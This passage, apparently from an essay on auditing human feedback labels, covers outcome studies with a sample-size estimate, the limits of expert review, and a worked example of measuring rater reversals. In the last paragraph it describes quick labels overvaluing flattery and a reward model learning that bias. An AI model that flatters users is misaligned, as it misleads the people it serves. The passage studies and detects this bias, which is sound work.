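Later outcomes, such as whether the two people made up, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But outcomes have many causes, so the auditor needs many people to detect the answer's effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with real conflicts, affirmation reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points, and the reported interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. An auditor would need roughly 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. That is practical for comparing two policies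 or testing one feature, such as flattery, but not for labelling thousands of individual pairs. Simulated outcomes, as in Liang and colleagues' shop, are much easier to collect, but their accuracy depends on the quality of the simulation.

Expert review works best where the standard is correctness. Wen and colleagues could tell that hurried raters were wrong about reading questions because several people without a time limit had already established the right answers. A specialist can find a dangerous drug interaction that a patient would miss. But specialists have no special authority over what the patient values, and they may be too lenient towards answers that sound like someone in their own profession.

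An auditor can combine these measures without collecting all of them for every pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs have quick labels, and the auditor randomly selects 200 for an informed second choice by the same raters. If 30 labels change, the estimated reversal rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points either way. The auditor can then check whether reversals are more common for some features. If raters reverse 20 of the 40 quick choices that favoured a flattering answer, but only 10 of the other 160, the quick labels systematically overvalue flattery, and a reward model that matches them has learned an inclusion error.
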